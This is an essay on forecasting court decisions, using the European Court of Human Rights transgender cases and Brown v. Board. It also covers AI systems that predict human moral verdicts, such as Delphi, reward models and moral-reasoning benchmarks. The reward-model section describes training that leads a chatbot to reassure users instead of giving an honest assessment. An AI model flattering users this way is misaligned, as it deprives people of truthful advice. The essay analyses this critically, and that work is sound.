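The judges' names are a better clue. Ten judges sat in both *Rees* and *Cossey*, and each voted the same way on private life both times. Of the eight who sat only in *Cossey*, six found a violation, so the vote narrowed because the bench had changed. By 2002, only Judge Palm remained from the *Cossey* bench, and she had dissented. A forecaster who followed appointments therefore had some reason to expect a change. But names can also mislead. Nicolas Bratza had argued the British government's side in *Cossey*, and in 2002 he sat as a judge and voted for Goodwin.

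Official opinions did not help predict when the Court would change course. At the time of the first three cases, a separate body, the European Commission of Human Rights, gave its opinion before the Court ruled. In each case it found a violation of one article or the other, and the Court disagreed. Anyone who treated the Commission's opinions as forecasts would have expected the change sixteen years too early.

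### Three ways to read the reversal

The dissents in *Cossey* show how much the results leave open. *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Palm, Foighel and Pekkanen* (1990) agreed with the majority that the case resembled *Rees* but reached different conclusions. Judge Martens thought *Rees* had been wrong, or at least that conditions in 1990 called for a different result. Judges Macdonald and Spielmann thought the wide latitude given to the state had been acceptable "at a pinch" in 1986 but no longer was, because the law in many European countries had clearly changed.

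If Martens was right that *Rees* was wrong when the Court decided it, the model's training data contain a legal mistake labelled "no violation". If Macdonald and Spielmann were right, that label was defensible in 1986, and the same Convention later came to require something different. One could also argue that the earlier judgments were right and the Court went wrong in 2002, perhaps because it should have left the question to Parliament. All three views fit the same four results, so a model that predicted all four correctly would give no reason to prefer any one view.

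The trend in the votes doesn't show which of them is better either. If the judges had been drifting towards a bad interpretation of the Convention, the same straight line would have predicted just as well that they would reach it.

The Court did rely on a trend of its own, counting the countries that recognised transgender people, but it used the trend to interpret the Convention rather than to forecast a decision. It reads the Convention "in the light of present-day conditions", so other countries' laws bear on what the Convention requires, much as a state court's views bear on a federal judge's *Erie* guess. It is debatable whether they should. If most countries had withdrawn recognition, few people would want the right to shrink as a result. The Court seems to have recognised this difficulty, because it also rested its decision on human dignity and on the lack of any real harm to others.

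### *Brown* and the cases that nobody brings

Accurate forecasts could also affect whether a court gets the chance to change course. Stiglitz's example is *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the United States Supreme Court held that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) had allowed separate facilities for Black and white people if they were equal. In the years before *Brown*, the Court had enforced the equality requirement more strictly but had declined to reconsider separation itself. Even Thurgood Marshall, who argued for the families, doubted that he had a majority. Stiglitz thinks a predictive model would probably have predicted that they would lose.

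Stiglitz's claim is a guess, and whether it holds depends on the model. In Brown v. Board of Education, the federal court in Kansas had ruled for the school board, so a rule that always predicts reversal would have predicted a win for the families, for reasons unrelated to segregation. The random forest that Katz, Bommarito and Blackman ran on two centuries of rulings covered 1954, so its forecast for the case would be one way to check the claim. But Stiglitz is probably right about any model that gave much weight to the Court's earlier rulings on segregation.

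Marshall and his colleagues went ahead despite their doubts. For this reason, Stiglitz expects heavy reliance on forecasts to slow the development of the law rather than stop it. In the earlier example, tenants lose their deposits because they paid in cash and have no receipt. If each tenant who challenges this rule has a 5 percent chance of getting it overturned, and a deposit is worth $2,000, the expected recovery is $100. A lawsuit costs the tenant $500, so a tenant who sees an accurate forecast will not sue or will accept a small settlement.

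If 20 tenants a year misjudge their chances and sue, and each case is an independent attempt, there is a 64 percent chance that the court will overturn the rule within the year. If forecasts deter 16 of them, the chance drops to 19 percent. Each of the 16 made a sensible decision, but most of the benefit of a better rule would have gone to later tenants, who don't share the cost of the lawsuit.

The tenants who don't go to court also generate no rulings, so the next version of the model will train on a record with few challenges to the rule, nearly all of them failures, and will keep predicting that challenges fail. Pasquale and Cashwell call predictive analytics "an engine of influence" for this reason. They add that if judges are biased against some kind of well-founded claim, lawyers who rely on forecasts may stop bringing it, and the bias then affects people who never reach a court.

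The loss extends beyond famous cases. Stiglitz argues that law develops mostly through small cases, in which a court decides that an earlier ruling does not quite fit new facts. When those cases settle, no judge explains where the rule ends. If the shortage of new rulings made the models less accurate, parties would misjudge their chances more often and more of them would end up in court, which would produce new rulings. The process may therefore partly correct itself, though Stiglitz sees no guarantee that it would stabilize at a healthy level.

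There is little direct evidence for any of this yet. Stiglitz cites research showing that American state courts decide fewer disputes about online consumer contracts than they used to, which has left that area of law less developed. This research shows that courts can come to produce less case law, but not that forecasts are the cause.

Goodwin's case suggests what might be lost if predictions decided which cases were funded. She applied in June 1995, after similar claims had failed in *Rees* and *Cossey*, and carried on after a third defeat in 1998. She had legal aid. If the people who granted it had required a model to predict a better than even chance of success, there would probably have been no *Goodwin* judgment. The lost cases also contributed to the result, although a table of wins and losses records them only as losses. In *Rees*, the Court told the United Kingdom to keep the law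 under review, and in 2002 it ruled against the government partly because of its inaction.

### What the forecasts are worth to everyone else

A reliable forecast helps most people with a legal dispute. Stiglitz describes experiments in which forecasts brought the two sides' expectations closer together, which makes it easier to settle. A worker who learns early that a claim is hopeless avoids the legal fees and perhaps a year of worry. Judges get more time for cases in which the law is unclear. Clearer guidance can also prevent some disputes.

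Stiglitz concludes that the best amount of predictability lies between none and total, and suggests that courts could adjust it by controlling the information they release. They could wait longer to announce which judges will hear a case. The federal appeals court in Washington names them about two months before argument, while some others wait until the morning of argument. Courts could also issue unsigned opinions or, more drastically, keep dissents unpublished, as the Court of Justice of the European Union does.

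The last two of these could easily backfire. If the Strasbourg court had hidden its dissents, Goodwin's lawyers would have known in 1998 only that applicants like her had lost three times, not that the latest defeat was by eleven votes to nine. Publishing individual votes makes ordinary cases easier to forecast, but it also lets people see which settled rules are weak. Without the votes, forecasters would have to rely more on the results alone, which in Goodwin's case strongly but wrongly suggested that she would lose. Announcing the panel later does not have this drawback.

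Pasquale and Cashwell would instead regulate the users. They want both sides to have access to critical forecasting tools, and anyone who uses one in a lawsuit to tell the judge and the other side. These rules would help a tenant whose landlord has better software, but they would not encourage a test case, because a tenant with equal access to an accurate forecast would still see a 5 percent chance of winning.

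### Warning judges who depart from the forecast

Forecasts may also influence judges. In March 2026, Chief Justice Roberts worried that ruling against a confident algorithmic prediction might take "a great deal of courage". Stiglitz treats this as a separate danger, since parties could bring an unpromising case and still lose because the judges did not want to contradict the forecast.

A court could turn that pressure into a policy by installing software that compares each draft judgment with the outcome predicted from similar cases and warns the judge when the two differ. A judge who had overlooked a precedent or misread a date could then fix the mistake before it harmed anyone. Two workers with the same complaint would also be less likely to get different results just because they had different judges.

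Suppose that over several years a judge's drafts depart from the forecast in 100 cases, of which 80 are mistakes and 20 are justified. If the warnings lead the judge to abandon nine in ten of each, the court avoids 72 mistakes and loses 18 good decisions. That is a clear improvement if all cases count equally, but one of the 18 might have ended the rule about receipts, and that decision would matter more than the others.

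The count also leaves out mistakes that draw no warning. If a judge denies a cash-paying tenant the deposit because every other judge does, the decision matches the forecast and the software issues no warning. The 90 changed decisions then enter the training data as new support for the old pattern, so the software's agreement score rises even though it has learned nothing more about the law. Albright found that algorithmic recommendations shift borderline bail decisions, which suggests that judges would respond to these warnings in much the same way.

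The effect of the warnings depends on how the court uses them. If only the judge sees them, they are a prompt to reread the file. If a supervisor counts them when deciding promotions, the judge has a personal reason to conform even when the departure is right, and a litigant could fairly complain that the judge had a stake in the outcome.

Courts that follow precedent already have a kind of warning when they are about to change course. In *Goodwin*, the European Court of Human Rights acknowledged that it should not depart from its earlier judgments without good reason. It then went through the old arguments about science, European practice and the register, which it could do because the earlier judgments had given reasons. A judge can't answer a prediction of "92 percent likely to be no violation" in the same way, because it comes without reasons. Software that showed the judge the closest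 earlier cases, without the percentage, would keep most of the benefit and give the judge reasons to respond to.

### The case for following the pattern

Most lawsuits are unlike *Brown* and *Goodwin*. They are about unpaid bills, dismissals and rent, and nobody involved wants the law to change. Judges who depart from the usual result in such cases are often wrong. Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm predicted misconduct less well than it did, and the federal judges who applied the wrong state's law to a car accident were not reforming the law. A judge who feels sure that a case is the next *Brown* is probably mistaken, and the litigant who loses as a result has to pay for an appeal.

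Consistency is also part of judging well. The Strasbourg court follows its own precedents for the sake of legal certainty, foreseeability and equality before the law. A change of course weakens all three. The British government had relied on three judgments in its favour, and Cossey had lost in 1990 on facts much like those in Goodwin's successful case.

These are strong reasons to use forecasts as a check on routine decisions. They also explain why a model's overall accuracy is such weak evidence of how well it predicts other decisions. If a court changes course in one case out of 200, a model that misses every such change loses half a percentage point of accuracy. Accuracy on later Strasbourg cases drops by much more than that, but changes in the law are only part of the reason.

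Treating like cases alike doesn't show whether the first case was decided correctly. In 1990, every judge who wrote about how Cossey's case compared with Rees's, whether in the majority or in dissent, thought the two were essentially the same. The similarity was a good reason for the majority to give Cossey the same answer only if the answer given to Rees was still acceptable, and eight of the eighteen judges thought it was not.

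## AI systems trained to predict human moral verdicts

The methods used to predict judges' decisions can also predict other people's moral judgments. A moral-verdict model is an AI system trained to predict how people judge an act, for example whether they would call it rude, acceptable or wrong. The best-known one is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put on a public website in October 2021. Visitors typed in an act and Delphi returned a short verdict. For "helping a friend spread fake news", it returned "it's bad". The site received more than four million queries.

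### Where the verdicts came from

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples from earlier datasets. Nearly nine in ten come from the Social Chemistry dataset. Its makers took 104,000 everyday situations from sources such as the advice column Dear Abby and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Paid online workers then wrote rules of thumb about these situations, for example that it is rude to run the blender at 5am.

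Jiang and colleagues turned these roughly 292,000 rules into about 1.45 million examples by rephrasing them as questions, adding details of the situation, or reversing the verdict so that the right response was to disagree. The Norm Bank therefore contains far fewer human judgments than examples.

A smaller source of Delphi's data was ETHICS, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021 to test whether language models could predict moral judgments. Its five parts cover justice, duties, virtues, wellbeing and everyday morality, and about 21,000 of Delphi's examples are based on the everyday morality part. The scenarios in that part avoid divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment, so most people should give the same answer. This makes the labels more dependable, but a high score is little evidence of how a model handles questions that divide people.

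Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that the crowdworkers were mostly white, educated Americans. This matters because rules of thumb about funerals, bosses and in-laws vary a good deal between countries.

Delphi started as a general language model with 11 billion parameters that a team including some of the same researchers had already trained on commonsense questions. Jiang and colleagues then trained it to produce two things for each act: a class (good, neutral or bad) and a phrase such as "it's rude". Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, give the quantity that such training usually minimises:

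loss = −Σ log p(verdict | situation)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the verdict the rater gave, and the sum runs over all the examples. If 80 of 100 raters call an act rude and 20 call it fine, the loss is lowest when the model gives "rude" a probability of 80 percent, regardless of which group is right. At best, then, the model reproduces a poll of the people who supplied the data, at the time they supplied it.

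### What the 92.8 percent measures

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on examples they had kept out of training.

| Task | Delphi | Always the most common answer | GPT-3, shown 30 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the act good, neutral or bad? | 80.4% | 40.6% | 49.9% |
| Is the act bad or not? | 93.5% | 66.1% | 68.9% |
| Agree or disagree with a stated norm | 98.0% | 50.0% | 82.2% |

Delphi clearly beat the baseline on every task. The last task is easier than it looks, because half of its statements are rules of thumb with their verdicts reversed, such as "it's rude to protect the feelings of others", which sounds wrong to almost anyone.

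The best-known figure, 92.8 percent, comes from a different test. Jiang and colleagues asked new crowdworkers, three for each verdict, whether Delphi's written verdicts were plausible. A majority accepted 91.2 percent of the verdicts on acts and 94.3 percent of the responses to stated norms, which average to 92.8 percent. The 2025 paper describes this average as the share of predictions that match the crowdworkers' labels, but a reader can find a verdict plausible without having chosen it. For example, "it's rude" and "it's okay" may both seem plausible for ignoring a friend's phone call.

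The 2025 paper also reports 79.5 percent for GPT-4, a 2023 model with no special training for the task. This result does not indicate how well current models would do.

### Two sources of error

Small changes in wording could reverse Delphi's verdict. It classed playing the drums at 12:15pm as okay and at 12:30pm as rude. It called genocide wrong, but "okay" if it created jobs. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi judged spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. Visitors also got racist and sexist answers, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days.

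The model's verdict that genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs is a failure of prediction, because hardly any crowdworker would agree. A better model would probably not make this mistake, and a test with enough strange questions would expose the error.

Other errors may arise because the model predicts its raters well. Delphi's verdict on eating with the left hand in India was "it's normal", although many people there consider the practice unclean. American crowdworkers might well give the same answer, and if they scored the test, they would mark Delphi's answer correct.

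To test Delphi for prejudice against a standard independent of the crowd's judgments, Jiang and colleagues used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 social groups to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of all the statements, and with about 6 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. Some of this disagreement may come from the wording, because "have" can be read as describing the world as it is. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2 percent, but some disagreement remained about homeless people and people from North Korea.

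The researchers also built a version that combines Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules based on the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on difficult questions from the public website, but 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. The right answers to the difficult questions came from a majority vote of five annotators, so the gain was only in agreement with the majority's verdicts.

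### Reporting a verdict and giving one

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as descriptive. It is meant to capture the fact that people think abandoning babies is bad, without claiming that it is bad. Talat and colleagues reply that a system cannot produce moral verdicts without prescribing, whatever its makers intended, because calling an act wrong means saying that people ought not to do it. They also object that Delphi's data mix moral verdicts with other kinds of advice. For example, drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad" but not immoral.

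Jiang and colleagues answered an earlier version of the critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views in many countries since 1981. The survey's staff do not necessarily endorse the majority opinions they publish. Treating Delphi's output as binding would require a further argument, which the researchers say they do not make.

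Delphi computes something like a survey result but does not present it as one. A survey might report that 80 percent of respondents in a given country and year disapprove of something. Delphi's answer was "it's wrong", without any mention of the people who disapproved or those who didn't. The website could have fixed much of this by printing "most of our American raters would call this wrong".

Better wording would not help when another program uses the verdicts. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues had a language model propose five ways to continue a story and used Delphi's scores to pick the most acceptable. In a later project, a team that included some of Delphi's makers used it to steer programs away from harmful actions in text-based games. In both cases the predicted opinion determines what happens next, so it works as a standard whatever it is called. Someone still has to defend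 the choice of that standard, even if it may be sensible for a children's story. Talat and colleagues are therefore right about these uses, though a model that only informs social scientists need not prescribe anything.

Delphi's critics are less convincing when they argue that a diverse set of judgments is a poor basis for ethics because the judgments conflict. Jiang and colleagues point out that moral philosophers normally start from conflicting intuitions and revise them until they fit together, a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. But the revising is the hard part, and Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi does not do it in the way the method requires.

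### Reward models

Companies that build chatbots also train models to predict human verdicts, usually about answers rather than acts. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score, r, such that the gap between the scores predicts the choice:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts a 73 percent chance that a rater prefers A. Training minimises the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

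The formula rewards correctly predicting which answer raters choose, whatever their reasons. Suppose a user asks whether it was all right to read a partner's private messages. One answer is reassuring, and the other explains that it was a breach of trust. If 70 percent of raters prefer the reassuring answer, the loss is lowest when that answer scores about 0.85 points higher, and the chatbot will learn to reassure. The raters may have liked its honesty, warmth or length, but the training data record only their choice.

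The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to both scores leaves it unchanged. A comparison between two bad answers therefore teaches the model which one raters disliked less, but not that both were bad.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, explains why a model should act in certain ways. These reasons give a model more to learn from than verdicts alone, though they can be mistaken too.

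### A chatbot against an ethicist

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 50 dilemmas that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had answered in The Ethicist, his New York Times advice column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice and on average found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly. Scientific American reports that the researchers concluded that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

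The study shows that people like the model's advice, which matters because people are more likely to follow advice they trust. It is harder to tell whether the advice was better. If an ethicist sees a consideration that most readers miss, those readers may also fail to notice that only one answer includes it. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, explain that experts normally improve through accurate feedback, which hard moral problems do not provide. The lack of feedback also makes it hard for anyone else to tell who the experts are. A bail judge's predictions, by contrast, can at least sometimes be checked against missed court dates.

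Style could also explain part of the preference. In an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. They preferred GPT-4's answers to the human ones, which came from university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this preference to the model's writing style. A better design would match the styles. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a comparison on 20 dilemmas from Appiah's column in which GPT-4 was given a sample of his writing so that style would not drive the ratings.

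In another study by Dillion and colleagues, people agreed with a GPT model's moral assessments slightly more often than with those of other people. A model can achieve this without any moral insight. Suppose 80 percent of people give one answer to every question and 20 percent give the other. Two people picked at random will agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a model that always gives the more common answer will agree with a random person 80 percent of the time. The model would score higher than the typical person on this measure even if the majority were wrong about everything.

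### Grading the reasoning

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that evaluations of moral ability mainly check whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others, Nature, 2026) describes this as testing for moral performance, the ability to produce appropriate outputs. It calls for tests of moral competence, the ability to produce those outputs because of morally relevant considerations. The Strasbourg models that classified cases correctly by relying on the word "represented" illustrate the difference.

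How a model reaches its verdicts matters most in new situations. A report from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works, gives the example of allocating organ transplants. A model that has matched doctors' choices by picking up an irrelevant pattern could fail badly when the pattern changes. Haas and colleagues recommend both adversarial tests, designed to expose this kind of failure, and tests for positive evidence of competence.

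*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six leading language models with philosophers and with people who had no training in ethics. On standard short scenarios, the models generally did better than the untrained people. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details, and on these the untrained people did better than the models. Standard scenarios make the task easier because the writer has already decided which facts to include. Legal models get the same kind of help when they read the facts in a finished judgment.

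The most detailed attempt to grade reasoning is *MoReBench* (2025), which contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. About three-fifths ask for advice to a person, and in the others an AI system has to decide for itself. For each dilemma, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. There are 23,018 criteria in all. A criterion might reward identifying someone whose interests are at stake or explaining how two considerations interact, and a few penalise things such as harmful advice. Each has a weight from 1 to 3, positive or negative. In outline:

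score = (weight of good criteria met + weight of bad criteria avoided) / total weight

A short rubric might have three good criteria, worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and one bad criterion worth 3. An answer that meets the first two good criteria, misses the third and avoids the bad one gets 8 points out of 9.

The researchers tested whether the rubrics favour one side of a dilemma by asking two groups of experts to write high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a modest bias, but the result suggests that the benchmark largely grades the reasoning separately from the verdict, as intended.

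Both scores are well below 1, even though experts wrote the answers. The experts had about 500 words each, so they may not have had room for everything in the rubric. They may also have disagreed with the two philosophers who wrote the rubric about what was worth mentioning, in which case the benchmark partly measures agreement with those philosophers. This is a better standard than agreement with a crowd's verdict, because readers can examine and dispute each criterion. But the rubric is still a label that people wrote, and an answer gets no credit for a good consideration that neither philosopher thought of.

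*MoReBench* mostly grades the text a model produces before its answer. For some commercial models, this text is only a summary of the reasoning and may leave out whatever decided the answer. A language model does the grading, and its decisions match a human expert's only moderately well, with a macro F1 of 0.76 on the group of answers where it did worst.

The benchmark's main result is that neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, coding and science predict how well it does on the benchmark. If that holds for newer models, progress in those subjects is weak evidence of progress in moral reasoning. The tested models reasoned better within some ethical theories than others, and did particularly well with Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty.

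### The argument carried over from courts

The reasons for doubting that agreement with judges amounts to good judging seem to apply to morality as well:

- Training pushes a moral-verdict model towards the answers that raters give.
- Raters are sometimes wrong.
- The agreement score counts every departure from the raters as an error.
- So a high agreement score cannot show that the model has better moral judgment than the raters.

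Likewise, a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths problems would reproduce their mistakes, and nobody would call it good at maths. As a moral example, Talat and colleagues note that most people in parts of Europe are prejudiced against Roma, and that a model trained on their verdicts could inherit this prejudice. If the raters approve of a landlord who turns away a Roma family, a model that labels the refusal wrong is marked incorrect.

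This conclusion is about the score and leaves open how good the model is. A model that gives the usual verdict may be better than most individual raters because it leaves out their random mistakes, as Goldberg's models did with psychologists. A modern chatbot has also been trained on much more than ratings, including philosophers' arguments, and may have learned things from them that the raters never considered. But if it corrected mistakes the raters share, its agreement score would fall, so a different test is needed to detect that improvement.

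Scores usually compare a model's verdict with the majority verdict of human raters, so a model loses a full point even if 40 percent of raters agree with it. Researchers could instead score how well a model predicts the split among raters. That would treat the minority more fairly, but it would still take the raters' opinions as the standard.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that if there are objective moral truths, combining many people's judgments may get closer to them, just as the average of many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar can be very accurate. Talat and colleagues discuss a similar contest over the weight of an ox and call the comparison a category error, because morality has no single answer that anyone can verify. They go too far, since a question can have a right answer that nobody can easily check. But if everyone misjudges the ox's legs and the average guess is off by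 50 kilos, weighing the ox reveals the error. Without an equivalent check for moral judgments, we can't tell a shared mistake from a correct consensus.

Some moral mistakes can be found without an independent standard of right and wrong. Delphi condemned torturing a cat in secret but permitted it "if others don't see it", so one of those verdicts must be wrong. The same kind of inconsistency would also be evidence against a crowd's verdicts.

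### If the majority cannot be wrong

Some theories of morality deny or weaken the second premise, that raters are sometimes wrong. On a simple form of relativism, an act is wrong in a society if most of its members disapprove of it. The majority could then never be wrong about its own society, and a model that predicted every majority verdict would be right every time. Its agreement score would prove that it had better moral judgment than any member who disagreed with the majority.

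Even then, the raters would have to represent the society. Delphi's crowdworkers are a narrow sample of Americans, so a simple relativist would regard its score as the result of a survey with a serious sampling problem.

This form of relativism also has an implication that few people will accept. In a society where most people approved of slavery, the abolitionists would have been wrong until they persuaded a majority, and persuading that majority would have made slavery wrong. Relativists can avoid this by basing morality on a society's deeper standards rather than on its members' current verdicts. But then most members can misapply their own standards, so the second premise is true again.

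Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what people would accept if they reasoned properly from their own values, so they also allow that a person's verdict can be mistaken. Someone who approves of the landlord may also believe that nobody should suffer for what other people have done. If the landlord's only reason is that another Roma family once left without paying, the two views conflict, and the person would probably give up the first after careful reflection. In that case, the verdict was wrong by the person's own standards. A model trained on quick verdicts would learn the approval, and its score would not reveal the conflict.

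So the agreement score measures whether verdicts are right only if the simplest relativism is true. The other views differ on what makes a verdict wrong, but under all of them a crowd can give a wrong verdict.

### Asking better-informed raters

A more promising reply is that raters do make mistakes, but a model could predict what they would say if they knew more and had thought longer. Rawls proposed something like this in 1951, in the essay that Jiang and colleagues cite as an inspiration for Delphi. He wanted to study the considered judgments of competent judges, meaning informed, reasonable and sympathetic people who had nothing to gain from the answer. Nobody checked whether the crowdworkers who gave quick verdicts on one-line descriptions met any of these conditions.

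Researchers could make some progress towards this by giving a few hundred people the relevant facts about a dilemma, the best arguments on each side and a day to discuss it, and recording their verdicts before and after. They could then train a model on these changes to predict how other people would change their minds, and test its predictions on new participants. Many moral mistakes rest on false beliefs, for example about what animals can feel or how a disease spreads, and better information should correct some of them.

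The result would depend on who prepared the information. A briefing on meat-eating could start with a slaughterhouse or with a farming family about to lose its income, and both accounts could be accurate. Deciding what raters need to know involves a judgment about what matters. People may also change their minds because an argument is eloquent.

Informed raters can still share a mistake, so the argument from courts applies to them too, though with less force. Someone could avoid this by specifying raters so well informed, impartial and careful that they are never wrong. A model that predicted their verdicts would have excellent moral judgment by definition. But no such people exist, so nobody could train the model on their verdicts or calculate its score. As the imagined raters improve, agreement with them becomes stronger evidence of good judgment but harder to measure.

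### Verdicts without authority

Agreement with a verdict has a value in law that it mostly lacks in morality. A final court's ruling binds people even if it is mistaken, so a lawyer who predicted that Mark Rees would lose in Strasbourg would have told him something he needed to know. Later courts would also have had a reason to follow the ruling.

A crowd's moral verdict has no comparable authority. If 80 percent of crowdworkers approve of reading a partner's messages, the partner has no duty to accept that verdict. It may be useful evidence, since the majority might have noticed something the others missed. But if the majority is mistaken, no one has a reason to follow its verdict, except perhaps to avoid disapproval. The crowdworkers also did not hear from the people affected, give reasons or allow an appeal. Talat and colleagues describe building moral rules from such judgments as "populism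 without democracy".

Manners are a partial exception. Wearing a bright orange shirt to a funeral is rude largely because the other mourners will take it as disrespectful, so accurately predicting their reaction largely answers the question. This is similar to asking what a reasonable viewer would make of Pepsi's fighter jet. Torturing a cat, by contrast, would be just as cruel if everyone approved. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included both kinds of question in the Norm Bank because they doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between morality and convention. Delphi's 92.8 percent therefore covers some questions that depend largely on what people think and others that don't depend on it at all.
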